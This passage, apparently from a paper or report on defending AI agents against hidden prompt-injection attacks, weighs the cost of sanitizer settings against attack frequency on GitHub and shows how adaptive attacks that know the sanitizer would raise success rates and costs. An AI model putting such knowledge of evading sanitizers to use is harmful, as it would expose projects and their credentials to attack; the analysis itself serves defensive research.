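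Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks in about one in 3.3 million items across GitHub. At that rate, the cautious setting would pay for itself only if a successful attack cost more than about $550,000. Some stolen credentials could do that much damage, but for most projects a sanitizer is justified only if they are more likely than average to be attacked.

The formula leaves out tasks that fail during an attack. Even if every attacked task failed, including them would add only $0.002 per request for the public project, unless the attacker's aim was to disrupt the work. The attack success rate affects the result much more, and a team should take it from adaptive attacks if it can. If attackers who knew the sanitizer raised the rate at the aggressive setting from 3% to 20%, the public project's cost would rise from $0.74 to $4.14 per request.
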